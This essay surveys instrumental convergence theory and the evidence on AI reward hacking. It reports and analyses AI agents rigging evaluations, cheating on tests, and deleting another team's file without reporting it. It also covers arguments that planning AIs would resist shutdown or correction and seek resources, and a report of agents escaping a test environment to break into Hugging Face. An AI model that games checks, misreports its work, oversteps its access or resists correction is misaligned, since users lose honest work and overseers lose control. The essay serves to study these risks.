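Satisficing means asking for enough instead of as much as possible. Suppose the town tells its software to reach a score of 4 and stop. The software can do this by building on the idle land, which gives (4, 4, 2, 2), a nearly ideal plan. But it could also clear the parks and fields and leave four hectares empty. That plan, (4, 4, 0, 0), meets the target equally well but is worth less to residents than full optimisation. The target limits how much land the software uses for the things included in the score, but it doesn't protect anything else.

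Even a modest target can give an AI a reason to seek control. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers an AI that should make 15 widgets and loses points equal to the square of any miss. Its expected loss is the variance of its output plus the squared gap between its average output and 15. Doing the job well closes that gap, but the AI can also reduce the variance by building spare capacity, controlling its suppliers and removing anyone who might interrupt production.

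Developers more often limit how hard a system optimises the proxy, by stopping training early or penalising a model for moving far from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping early. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that the proxy and the goal go together across typical outputs, but "optimizing too hard" leads outside that range. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, some proxy combined with the right limit on capability does better than an uninformed agent, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Limiting capability also means giving up whatever a more capable system could have achieved, which is hard to persuade a developer to do while rivals continue.

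Another approach is to limit side effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot keeps every omitted attribute exactly as it was, any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. The town's software would use the idle land and stop, never reaching the ideal plan, which requires giving land to parks. The greater difficulty is that someone must list everything the robot should leave alone, and the problem arose because nobody could write that list. Researchers have tried penalising changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do robustly.

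Uncertainty about the objective helps with errors that the designers can imagine. Suppose the software assigns probability 1 to shops counting and equal probabilities to the second good being offices or parks. Maximising its expected score gives (8, 2, 2, 0), worth 5.66, compared with 4.90 when it assigned probability 1 to the wrong objective. The parks survive, but the playing fields disappear because neither possibility includes them.

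Reward models behave in a similar way. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses several reward models instead of one, so a chatbot gains less from exploiting any single model's quirks. Yang and colleagues left a random share of the rubric out of the judge's score at each training step. In the largest science runs, leaving out about half of it cut the fall from 21.5 points to 16.4. Neither method can catch a mistake that all the models or criteria share.

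Periodic correction by people has the best theoretical support. In the town, the council could let the software fill the idle land and then tell it to count parks and fields instead. The software would move land back towards the ideal of three hectares each. Once it got there, the council would have to step in again, or the software would carry on until there were no shops or offices.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each round brings an improvement if three conditions hold: the proxy always contains the attributes that people would currently gain most from increasing, the robot wastes nothing, and it changes the world slowly compared with the time between corrections. Combining corrections with a ban on side effects can reach the best possible state. If the robot might be wasteful, the best guaranteed result is no gain, which people get by switching it off at once.

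Results from practice are more modest. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports simulations that retrained the reward model over several rounds. Over-optimisation decreased as the reward models came closer to the gold standard, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and over-optimisation never disappeared. Marklund and colleagues regard continual learning of people's preferences as a promising remedy whose limits are not yet known.

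All such schemes depend on people noticing what they are losing while they can still get it back, and on the robot not interfering when they change its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumes that the robot won't interfere. But a robot that planned ahead would predict that the next correction would lower its score on its current measure, which would give it a reason to interfere.

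## Why would different goals lead to the same pursuit of resources and control?

An AI that plans ahead has a reason to stop people from changing its objective, almost whatever that objective is. Several researchers have argued that almost any objective also gives it a reason to stay switched on, become more capable and gather resources. If they are right, people can predict a good deal about how a powerful AI would behave without knowing its objective, and most of those predictions are worrying.

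### Omohundro's chess robot

Most later versions of this argument go back to Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). Omohundro, an AI researcher, used "drives" to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He presented the paper at a conference in March 2008. His main example in the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He told the audience that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will fight anyone who tries to unplug it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

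Omohundro's reasoning starts with self-improvement. A better way of learning chess helps the robot in every future game rather than just one, so upgrades to its own software are among the most valuable actions open to it. Its designers could lock it out of its own code, but he expected a clever enough machine to look for a way around the lock, perhaps by building a second program to do the computations it could not do itself.

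An upgrade can also do lasting damage. If a careless change made the robot prefer draughts, it would waste its whole future by its present standards. It therefore has a reason to study itself and clarify its goals before it changes anything. Omohundro thought this would lead the robot towards a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. He relied on a result from economics showing that an agent whose choices fit no such function can lose resources for nothing. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep buying tickets round the loop without becoming better off. A machine inspecting its own design could remove such inconsistencies in advance, whereas markets and evolution eliminate only those that a rival is already exploiting.

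The robot would then guard its goals because, as Bostrom had argued in 2003, it would judge any change to them by the goals it already had. Omohundro allowed three exceptions, in which an agent might change its goals. It might have an unusual goal that refers to its own goals. It might delete parts of a very long list of preferences to save memory. Or it might make itself want revenge and let its rivals know, because a believable threat to retaliate, whatever the harm to itself, would deter them.

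A robot whose goal is to play chess has a reason to protect itself even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't play when it is switched off. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro added that if the robot had copies, losing any one machine would matter less. Each copy would still usually protect itself, since it could be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

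The reason to acquire resources is nearly as simple. More computing power helps the robot run its algorithms, money buys chess books and tutors, and almost every goal takes some space, time, energy and matter. The robot would also have reason to use its resources efficiently, since saving a unit of energy is as useful to it as acquiring one.

### Bostrom's restatement

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because they would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He listed survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People with very different aims file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way, but we wouldn't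 normally say they have a drive to do so.

Resources and abilities sought as a means to a goal are worth having only while they serve that goal. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life, and then digests part of its own brain, which it now needs less. An agent that had finished its task might likewise give up its abilities.

Bostrom warned, though, that a task can be harder to finish than it looks. Suppose an agent wants to make 32 paperclips and has made them. It can't be certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it keeps testing them and acquires more equipment to do so. Each test adds less certainty than the one before. But the agent has no reason to stop if it gives up nothing by using the resources and has nothing better to do.

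### Taking from a region the agent ignores

These arguments were verbal. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gave a mathematical model of the part about resources. The model divides the universe into separate regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, using up some resources and perhaps gaining others. Its total score is the sum of its scores for the final state of each region. The agent is indifferent to a region if its score for that region is the same whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares asked whether the agent would leave such a region alone.

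In their illustration, the Bit Universe, each region is a string of zeros and ones. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to flip a bit. In a small case with two regions, the agent wants ones in a region that reads 0000. People live in the other region, which reads 1010, and the agent is indifferent to it. If the agent leaves the people's region alone, the best it can do is burn two of its own bits to flip the other two, for a score of two. It can score four by burning all four of the people's bits and flipping all four of its own, so it destroys every bit in the people's region.

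Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove this in general. If an agent can get more resources out of a region than it puts in, and those resources would let it achieve a better result elsewhere, then every optimal strategy takes from that region. Mild concern for the region doesn't change this. In the example, the agent would still take something as long as the most it could gain or lose from changes to the people's region was under two points. Strong concern may not help the people either, because the agent has its own idea of a good region. If it wanted ones everywhere, it would flip or burn the noughts in 1010, and people who liked 1010 would still lose it.

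In the model, a powerful AI would leave the Earth's resources alone only if taking them used up more resources than it gained. That is hard to believe of a planet where each square metre of land gets about ten million joules of sunlight a day. The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are too abundant for an AI to bother with ours, but richer sources elsewhere would not be enough to protect the Earth. Others expect AI to trade and cooperate with people. In the model it does so for as long as trade brings in more resources than force, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares think is a reasonable assumption only while the AI is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

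They admit that the proofs are easy, and the results depend mostly on the assumptions. The model assumes that the agent knows what every action will lead to, stands outside the physical world, and meets other agents only as parts of a region whose behaviour it can predict. The agent's score depends only on how things end up, so the model cannot represent an agent that objects to theft regardless of the outcome.

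### Counting possible goals

That model requires someone to decide what the agent cares about. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this choice in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by counting across possible goals. They used Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states that each carry a reward. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward.

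Suppose an agent can either stop at once, which leaves it in one permanent end state, or move to a hub and choose among three other end states. It cares only about where it ends up. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four are beyond the hub, so moving there is best with probability 3/4. With *n* end states beyond the hub, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is about 91 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for ninety-nine. The agent has no built-in wish to survive, but it usually avoids stopping because most of the end states it might prefer are beyond the hub.

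The result doesn't depend on any particular distribution of rewards. Any four rewards, say 10, 4, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Stopping gets the 10 in six of these, and the hub is better in the other 18. When Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open, they mean that, whatever the rewards, the choice with more options does at least as well as the other in at least half of the rearrangements. They prove this by pairing each rearrangement that favours stopping with one that favours the hub, made by swapping the reward for stopping with the reward of one particular state beyond the hub. This works only in environments with a certain symmetry, where the options behind one choice include a relabelled copy of the options behind the other.

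They define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to get what it might want from there:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state *s*, with rewards multiplied by γ for each step into the future. *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't change. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front converts the total into a rate per step. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the stopped state has a POWER of 1/2 and the hub has 3/4.

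The move that leads to more power is not always the best one. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the second move is best with probability 2/3 because the first is usually a detour. How much the agent values later rewards also matters. An agent that cared only about its next step would be as likely to stop as to move to the hub, if the rewards for those two states came from the same distribution.

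For agents that care about their long-run average reward, the main result is that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, if shutdown is a single state with no way out. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost ends the game, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes possible. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most look nothing like the game's own scoring. A sequel by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised the first paper's bound for its toy environment from at least half to at least three-quarters. It also extended the results to agents that do not act optimally, including some that settle for a good enough option.

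Turner and colleagues also conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They cautioned that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI will seek power.

### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often run together: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Predictions of catastrophe depend on the third claim, which doesn't follow from the other two. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly objects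 that the usual scenarios give an intelligent agent one overriding goal. It argues that evolved agents such as humans have many goals, and that a truly intelligent AI would have to be just as flexible.

Having several goals protects people only if some of those goals favour them. An agent that wanted paperclips, staples and steel shelving would want the Earth's iron for all three. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because of his other goals, and the dispute is over whether an AI would have goals like those.

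Thorstad's criticism of Turner's theorems, which he began in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), is harder to answer. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it harmlessly counts sheep. With ten such states added to the small case above, Dreamland contains ten of the thirteen end states, so by the same counting the agent goes there with probability 10/13, or about 77 per cent. If that is right, designers can easily remove the danger. One could reply that a clever agent would see ten ways of counting sheep as much the same, and Thorstad has some sympathy with this. But then the number of states on each side was not a good guide to the agent's behaviour in the original case either.

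That seems right as an objection to counting, but a simpler argument for survival doesn't involve counting. A running agent can always do nothing, which is the only option a destroyed agent has, and it can usually do other things too.

### Useful to have and rational to pursue

Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are chosen at random, but still finds much less convergence than Bostrom did. His argument appears in *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the paper he published in 2024 as "Instrumental Divergence". Being a billionaire would help Gallow get what he wants, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he might fail and he values the time it would take more than the money. An AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by stopping to amass resources.

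Gallow proves that in a single choice between any two acts, randomly drawn desires are as likely to favour one as the other. This has little bearing on Bostrom's claim, which is about getting into a better position for later choices. In sequences of choices, Gallow does find some biases, including one towards keeping one's desires, as Bostrom thought, and one towards acts that leave more choices for later. For example, if an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's, only one plan takes the prize today and many plans wait, so random desires will probably favour waiting.

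Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. This bias can work against survival, because a highly novel and disruptive agent might leave more to chance by staying alive than by shutting down. He concludes that the thesis contains "some grains of truth" but gives at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) defends a version of the thesis against Thorstad and Gallow. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and probabilities of those outcomes, that it can bring about. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the extra range extends in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival and free information fit this pattern fairly well, and general-purpose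 resources such as money fit it under more idealised assumptions.

Real choices usually mean giving up some options to get others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In a second position, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that would be happy with anything but one disaster does better in the first position, where it can rule the disaster out and be certain of satisfaction, than in the second, where its chance is at most 5/6. An agent that wants just one of the four outcomes does better in the second position, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which position is more powerful therefore depends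 on the agent's goals.

Tarsney makes an exception for near-absolute power. The ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would tempt most agents of this kind, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. So the thesis predicts more about an AI with a good chance of overpowering everyone than about one surrounded by strong rivals, for which seeking power is risky and means giving up other things it may want.

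A further objection, from Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), is that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal. Sharadin considers two accounts, that an action promotes a goal by making success more probable or by fitting the goal, and argues that both undermine the frightening conclusion. One difficulty with the first is that an action can only make success more probable compared with some alternative. A robot sent to fetch milk improves its chances by buying a second van if the alternative is doing nothing, but perhaps not if the alternative is walking to the shop.

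The formal models avoid this problem because their agents compare complete plans and choose the one with the highest expected score. But this assumes that AI will behave as if it maximises expected utility. Omohundro thought that rational self-improvement would lead AI to behave this way. Tarsney adopts the assumption but is sceptical of arguments that any sufficiently optimised system must do so.

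### Would a rational agent keep its goal?

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler object specifically to the claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Instrumental rationality means taking suitable means to whatever ends one has. If the paperclip machine drops its goal and takes up poetry, it has not neglected the means to making paperclips before the switch, and afterwards it no longer has that goal. They argue that it therefore never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

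One reader, replying to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* on LessWrong, called this a debate over words. The reader argued that the agents to fear are those that want something incompatible with human values, and want it in the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him a happy murderer, and he would have needed no theory of rationality to do so. Another commenter argued that developers will probably build AI systems that judge the whole future by their present values, because humans roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AI any other way.

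Anyone who gives these replies concedes that an agent keeps its goal because of how people build it, and not because it is rational. A machine built to score every plan by how many paperclips it yields would still turn down the switch to poetry before the question of timing came up.

### Are trained systems like random draws?

Turner, Gallow and Tarsney all reason about agents whose goals could be almost anything, but no developer chooses goals at random. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some rearrangements of the rewards are more likely than others. Gallow accepts the assumption of random goals without defending it, and Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

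Thorstad illustrates the point with his own values. He assigns 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. If the numbers were swapped, he would rob her. With blackmail and murder added to the list, the great majority of rearrangements favour some crime, but that doesn't make him more likely to commit one. His values came from learning and upbringing, and an AI's values will come from its training. Thorstad also argues that language models already understand morality well. He gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood the question, but weaker evidence of what such a system would do with real power, since a paperclip maximiser that understood people could give the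 same answer.

Training can bias an agent's goals and behaviour in more than one direction. Developers reward helpful and harmless behaviour, which should make dangerous goals rarer than they would be in a random draw. They also train agents to finish long, difficult tasks, and agents that secure what they need and get past obstacles may finish more of them. Training could therefore directly reward the behaviour Omohundro worried about, and theorems about rearranged rewards can't establish which influence is stronger.

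Turner still likes the mathematics of his theorems, but he now thinks that optimal policies are a misleading way to think about alignment. He says the original paper made a serious mistake by treating reward as a trained agent's goal. He thinks better of the sequel, which relies instead on the ability to redirect a decision-maker towards many different outcomes by changing its reward, its utility function or some other setting. He considers it informative about agents that choose by results, such as how many diamonds or paperclips a decision will lead to. By September 2024 he was also less gloomy about the technical side of alignment than when he wrote the first paper.

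### The claim that survives

The case for concern depends less on randomly drawn goals than the counting theorems suggest. Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw no goals at random, and their agent takes what people need because it plans, has a use for more resources, can get them easily, and has an objective that gives too little weight to the damage. Gallow's milk robot does not meet the second condition, since extra resources would only slow it down. An agent that tries to maximise viewing time and can plan months ahead could nearly always use more servers and data. The concern hardly applies to a system that only ranks clips, because it makes no plans to acquire anything.

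So instrumental convergence is a conditional claim about capable agents with open-ended goals, and high intelligence alone doesn't meet the conditions. Developers can influence each condition, for instance by giving agents narrow tasks with a clear end, by making resources hard to seize, or by training agents to care about how they get results. But as Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips illustrates, a task with a clear end for its designers may not have one for the agent.

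An agent can seek power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that whoever names a topping will get it. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses by it. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, as a town council and its software might over a change to the software's objective.

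## Do present AI systems pursue narrow objectives at the expense of what people want?

Present AI systems sometimes pursue narrow objectives at the expense of what people want, but seldom in the way the early stories suggested. Wiener's bottle factory carried out its instructions without accounting for anything its owner had left unsaid. A language model learns by predicting enormous amounts of human writing, and later training turns it into an assistant, so it usually infers what people leave unsaid. If asked to order paperclips for an office of twelve, it will probably suggest a few boxes.

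Some AI safety researchers agree. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub called most current language models "pretty well aligned". evhub would probably choose the values that Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, would reach after ideal reflection over those a median human would reach. The rest of the essay explains why evhub is still very worried about future systems.

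### Understanding a wish and acting on it

The usual reply to this good news is that an AI can understand a wish without aiming to fulfil it. A confidence trickster understands what his victims want better than most honest people do, and he uses that understanding to rob them. This argument applies the orthogonality thesis to understanding people.

The way developers train language models partly supports this reply. Predicting text teaches a model what people mean, but much of the later training rewards it for passing tests or finishing tasks, and a computer program often checks the result. That training could teach the model to use its understanding to pass the program's checks.

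Something like this does happen. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* tested four leading models on 24 versions of a simple sorting task, varying the difficulty, the threats attached to failure and the wording of the ban on cheating. When the task was impossible, the agents often rigged the evaluation, even where the prompt explicitly forbade it. They often acknowledged that they were being dishonest to avoid failing. Clearer instructions would not have helped much, because these agents could already describe the rule they were breaking.

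The reply shows that understanding is not enough for good behaviour, but measurement is needed to find out how often systems understand what people want and still behave badly.

### Tests built on the paperclip story

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues compared models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on human feedback. They expected the directly trained models to be more likely to adopt instrumental goals of their own, and in one case a model tasked with making money turned to copying itself. But such models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training method.

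The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* makes a tighter comparison by giving the same tasks, with the same available short cuts, to two sibling models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one of which had reinforcement learning added. That model took the short cuts substantially more often. Across 13 models from four companies, the rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for a model in DeepSeek's R1 family. The training method therefore seems to matter, although skipping a verification step is much less serious than self-replication.

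In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) ran a test closer to the original story. Living things need enough food, water and warmth, but too much of any of them does harm. The study tested whether a language model could keep such needs in balance over a long run or would push one of them up without limit. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each went through four text-only exercises, ten times per exercise, with 100 steps in every run. At each step the model saw the current levels and its latest reward, then chose how much to take.

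Both models could generally hold a single level near its target, but they frequently failed with two. In one run, GPT-4o mini let the second level climb to 287 above its target by step 28. It soon began adding 15, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, until it was adding 325 at a time. By step 99 the level was almost 11,000 above target.

In another exercise, the model could harvest ten units per step from two goods, and the more it had of either, the less each further unit was worth. Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its harvest fairly evenly for a few steps, then drifted towards the first good, and from step 11 harvested only that one. It finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. A hint about the need for balance improved results considerably, but in some runs the model still ended up favouring one good.

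Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that language models look balanced on the surface but are biased underneath towards maximising one thing without limit. Their examples do look like that, but these models also ruined their own scores, unlike the paperclip machine, which ruins the world by raising its score. In the first exercise, the reward fell as a level moved away from its target, and in the second, an even split would have earned more.

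One explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest, that a model starts to imitate its recent actions, fits the run of fives better. A system trying to get as much as possible would have no reason to work up to 325 in equal steps, but a system that continues patterns in text might. Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no overall failure rates, and some runs succeeded to the end. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The tests are decent evidence that a model can follow a limit for a while and then stop following it, but weak evidence of any drive to maximise.

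### How often agents cheat

There is far more evidence on reward hacking, which Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". This is an everyday case of pursuing a narrow objective, because the agent passes the checks without doing the work the user wanted.

The widest current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in early December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and the company runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it.

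In one scenario, a user asks an agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. This resembles the case of the town whose software built over the parks, because the measure of success left out the other team's work.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Three Google models cheated more often: Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

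Cheating rates differ nearly eightyfold between the best and worst models, so it is hard to argue that training capable AI on automatic checks inevitably leads to cheating. Astra is among the most capable models available, so on these tasks at least, its developer didn't have to choose between ability and honest work. Google's models differ almost eightfold, which makes it hard to attribute the results to a company's general approach. Something in how developers train particular models makes a large difference, but the scores aren't enough to identify it.

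But a low score on one set of tests may not carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took the short cuts in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. Yet METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that a later Claude model, Opus 4.6, tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts on an early version of a test called MirrorCode (cited in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, 2026).

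*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives figures for the institute's cybersecurity tests. Over 475 runs, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1 per cent, the highest rate among the five models, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent, the lowest. The institute attributes the behaviour largely to training techniques, including alignment training, and not to capability alone.

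The wording of instructions also affects how often models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average but solved the task honestly only 26.1 per cent of the time. A stern prompt, which listed what they must not do and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still cheated under it, and four cheated more when told not to. A firm instruction therefore prevented most of the cheating, which one wouldn't expect if the models had a fixed goal of passing at any cost. But users don't normally think to list forbidden methods when they ask for help.

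Test scenarios contain temptations by design, so multiplying these rates by the number of tasks AI does each day would not give the total number of incidents. User reports give some idea of what happens outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from public posts, which an AI model sorted into overlapping categories. It labels 6 per cent as reward hacking, 17 per cent as destructive actions and 43 per cent as overeagerness. About four in five reports involved negligible or minor harm, and 3.4 per cent involved severe harm. The reports are unverified, and people who got what they wanted had little reason to post, so the collection can't show how often these problems occur. It does suggest that agents that do too much bother users more often than agents that fake success.

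### Cheating that spreads

Most of these tests examine an agent working alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, asked what happens when agents can see each other's work, as they often do in practice. He ran 17 preregistered experiments, meaning that he fixed the design and analysis in advance, with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. (An agent that worked for several rounds counts once for each.)

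Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which expected a wrong answer. An agent could pass it only by writing code to fit the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway, or stop and report the fault.

Vaid did most of the work with one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The rows below come from different experiments with that model, so small differences between them mean little.

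| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| A cheat with no label | 64% |
| A cheat with no label, and a warning from an honest teammate | 21% |
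| An accepted cheat, and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |

The study's most quoted result, the jump from 7 to 94 per cent, comes from this one model, and others changed less. The cheating rate of gpt-5.6-terra rose from 17 to 58 per cent when it could see a single accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also notes another team's finding that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more readily than an OpenAI one, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

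He considers whether an accepted cheat acts as permission or simply supplies a method that works. There is some evidence for both. He told 68 agents working alone that the system accepts code which passes the visible tests, but showed them no cheat. Although the rule against cheating still stood, 30 of them cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty record and were not told this. But a third of agents copied from work that a reviewer had almost always rejected, which permission alone does not easily explain.

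Cheating also spread when nothing marked it as accepted. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. When honest agents issued warnings, the final share reached only 12 per cent.

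The habit of cheating lasted only under some conditions. Agents that moved on to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70 per cent of the time if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, and 32 per cent if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. In the big networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The models themselves had not changed, so the habit must have carried over through the text the agents could read.

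Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only one kind of task, so it is unclear how often such outbreaks start on their own in real work. Still, his results fit poorly with the idea of an agent that pursues one narrow goal in every setting. Luna mostly followed the user's rule until its surroundings indicated that passing the check was what counted. The narrow objective came partly from the automatic check and the shared record, and a developer who tested the model alone would have missed most of the problem.

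### From bounded tasks to open-ended goals

An agent that cheats on a coding task has usually achieved its goal once the code passes. The theory of shared instrumental goals, by contrast, concerns agents whose objectives keep giving them a use for more resources. None of these tests gives an agent both such an objective and a real means of acquiring resources. BioBlue came closest, but it let the model harvest only ten units at a time.

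Some incidents resemble one step of that theory, in which an agent seeks things outside its task because they would help with it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that in July a group of OpenAI agents got out of a controlled test environment and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. But their goal was limited to a test score, and nothing in the report suggests that they sought the access for any other purpose.

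An agent's deeper goals can't be reliably inferred from its cheating rate. A model that cheats on half its tasks may only have a habit of getting past checks, which training rewarded. AISI similarly warns that cheating doesn't imply a humanlike intention to deceive. A model that never cheats might still have a bad long-term goal that small tests give it no reason to act on. Cheating and deeper goals may be connected, since InternetUA also mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Cheating is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't measure what a model would do with power.

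No experiment on present models can settle Bensinger and colleagues' prediction about superintelligence. Researchers can't give an agent the power to overrule everyone and see what it does, so they have to infer what it would do from its behaviour in situations where an attempt to overrule people would fail.

Anthropic had to make that inference about its own models in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), where it argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. It claimed, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. It also listed ways it could be wrong. For example, the models might recognise tests more often than it believes, and their tendencies might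 change suddenly as they get larger.

In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

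## Can competition crowd out human goods when nobody is in charge?

People could lose much of what they value even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. If owners who give up things they value gain resources faster than owners who don't, they may eventually hold most of the world's wealth. Bostrom made this argument before he wrote about paperclips. His *Existential Risks* (2002) catalogued ways in which humanity might die out or permanently lose most of its potential. One of them, a badly programmed superintelligence, is much like the Riemann story. In another, which he called a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually evolves, without any programming mistake, until the things we value have vanished or nearly vanished.

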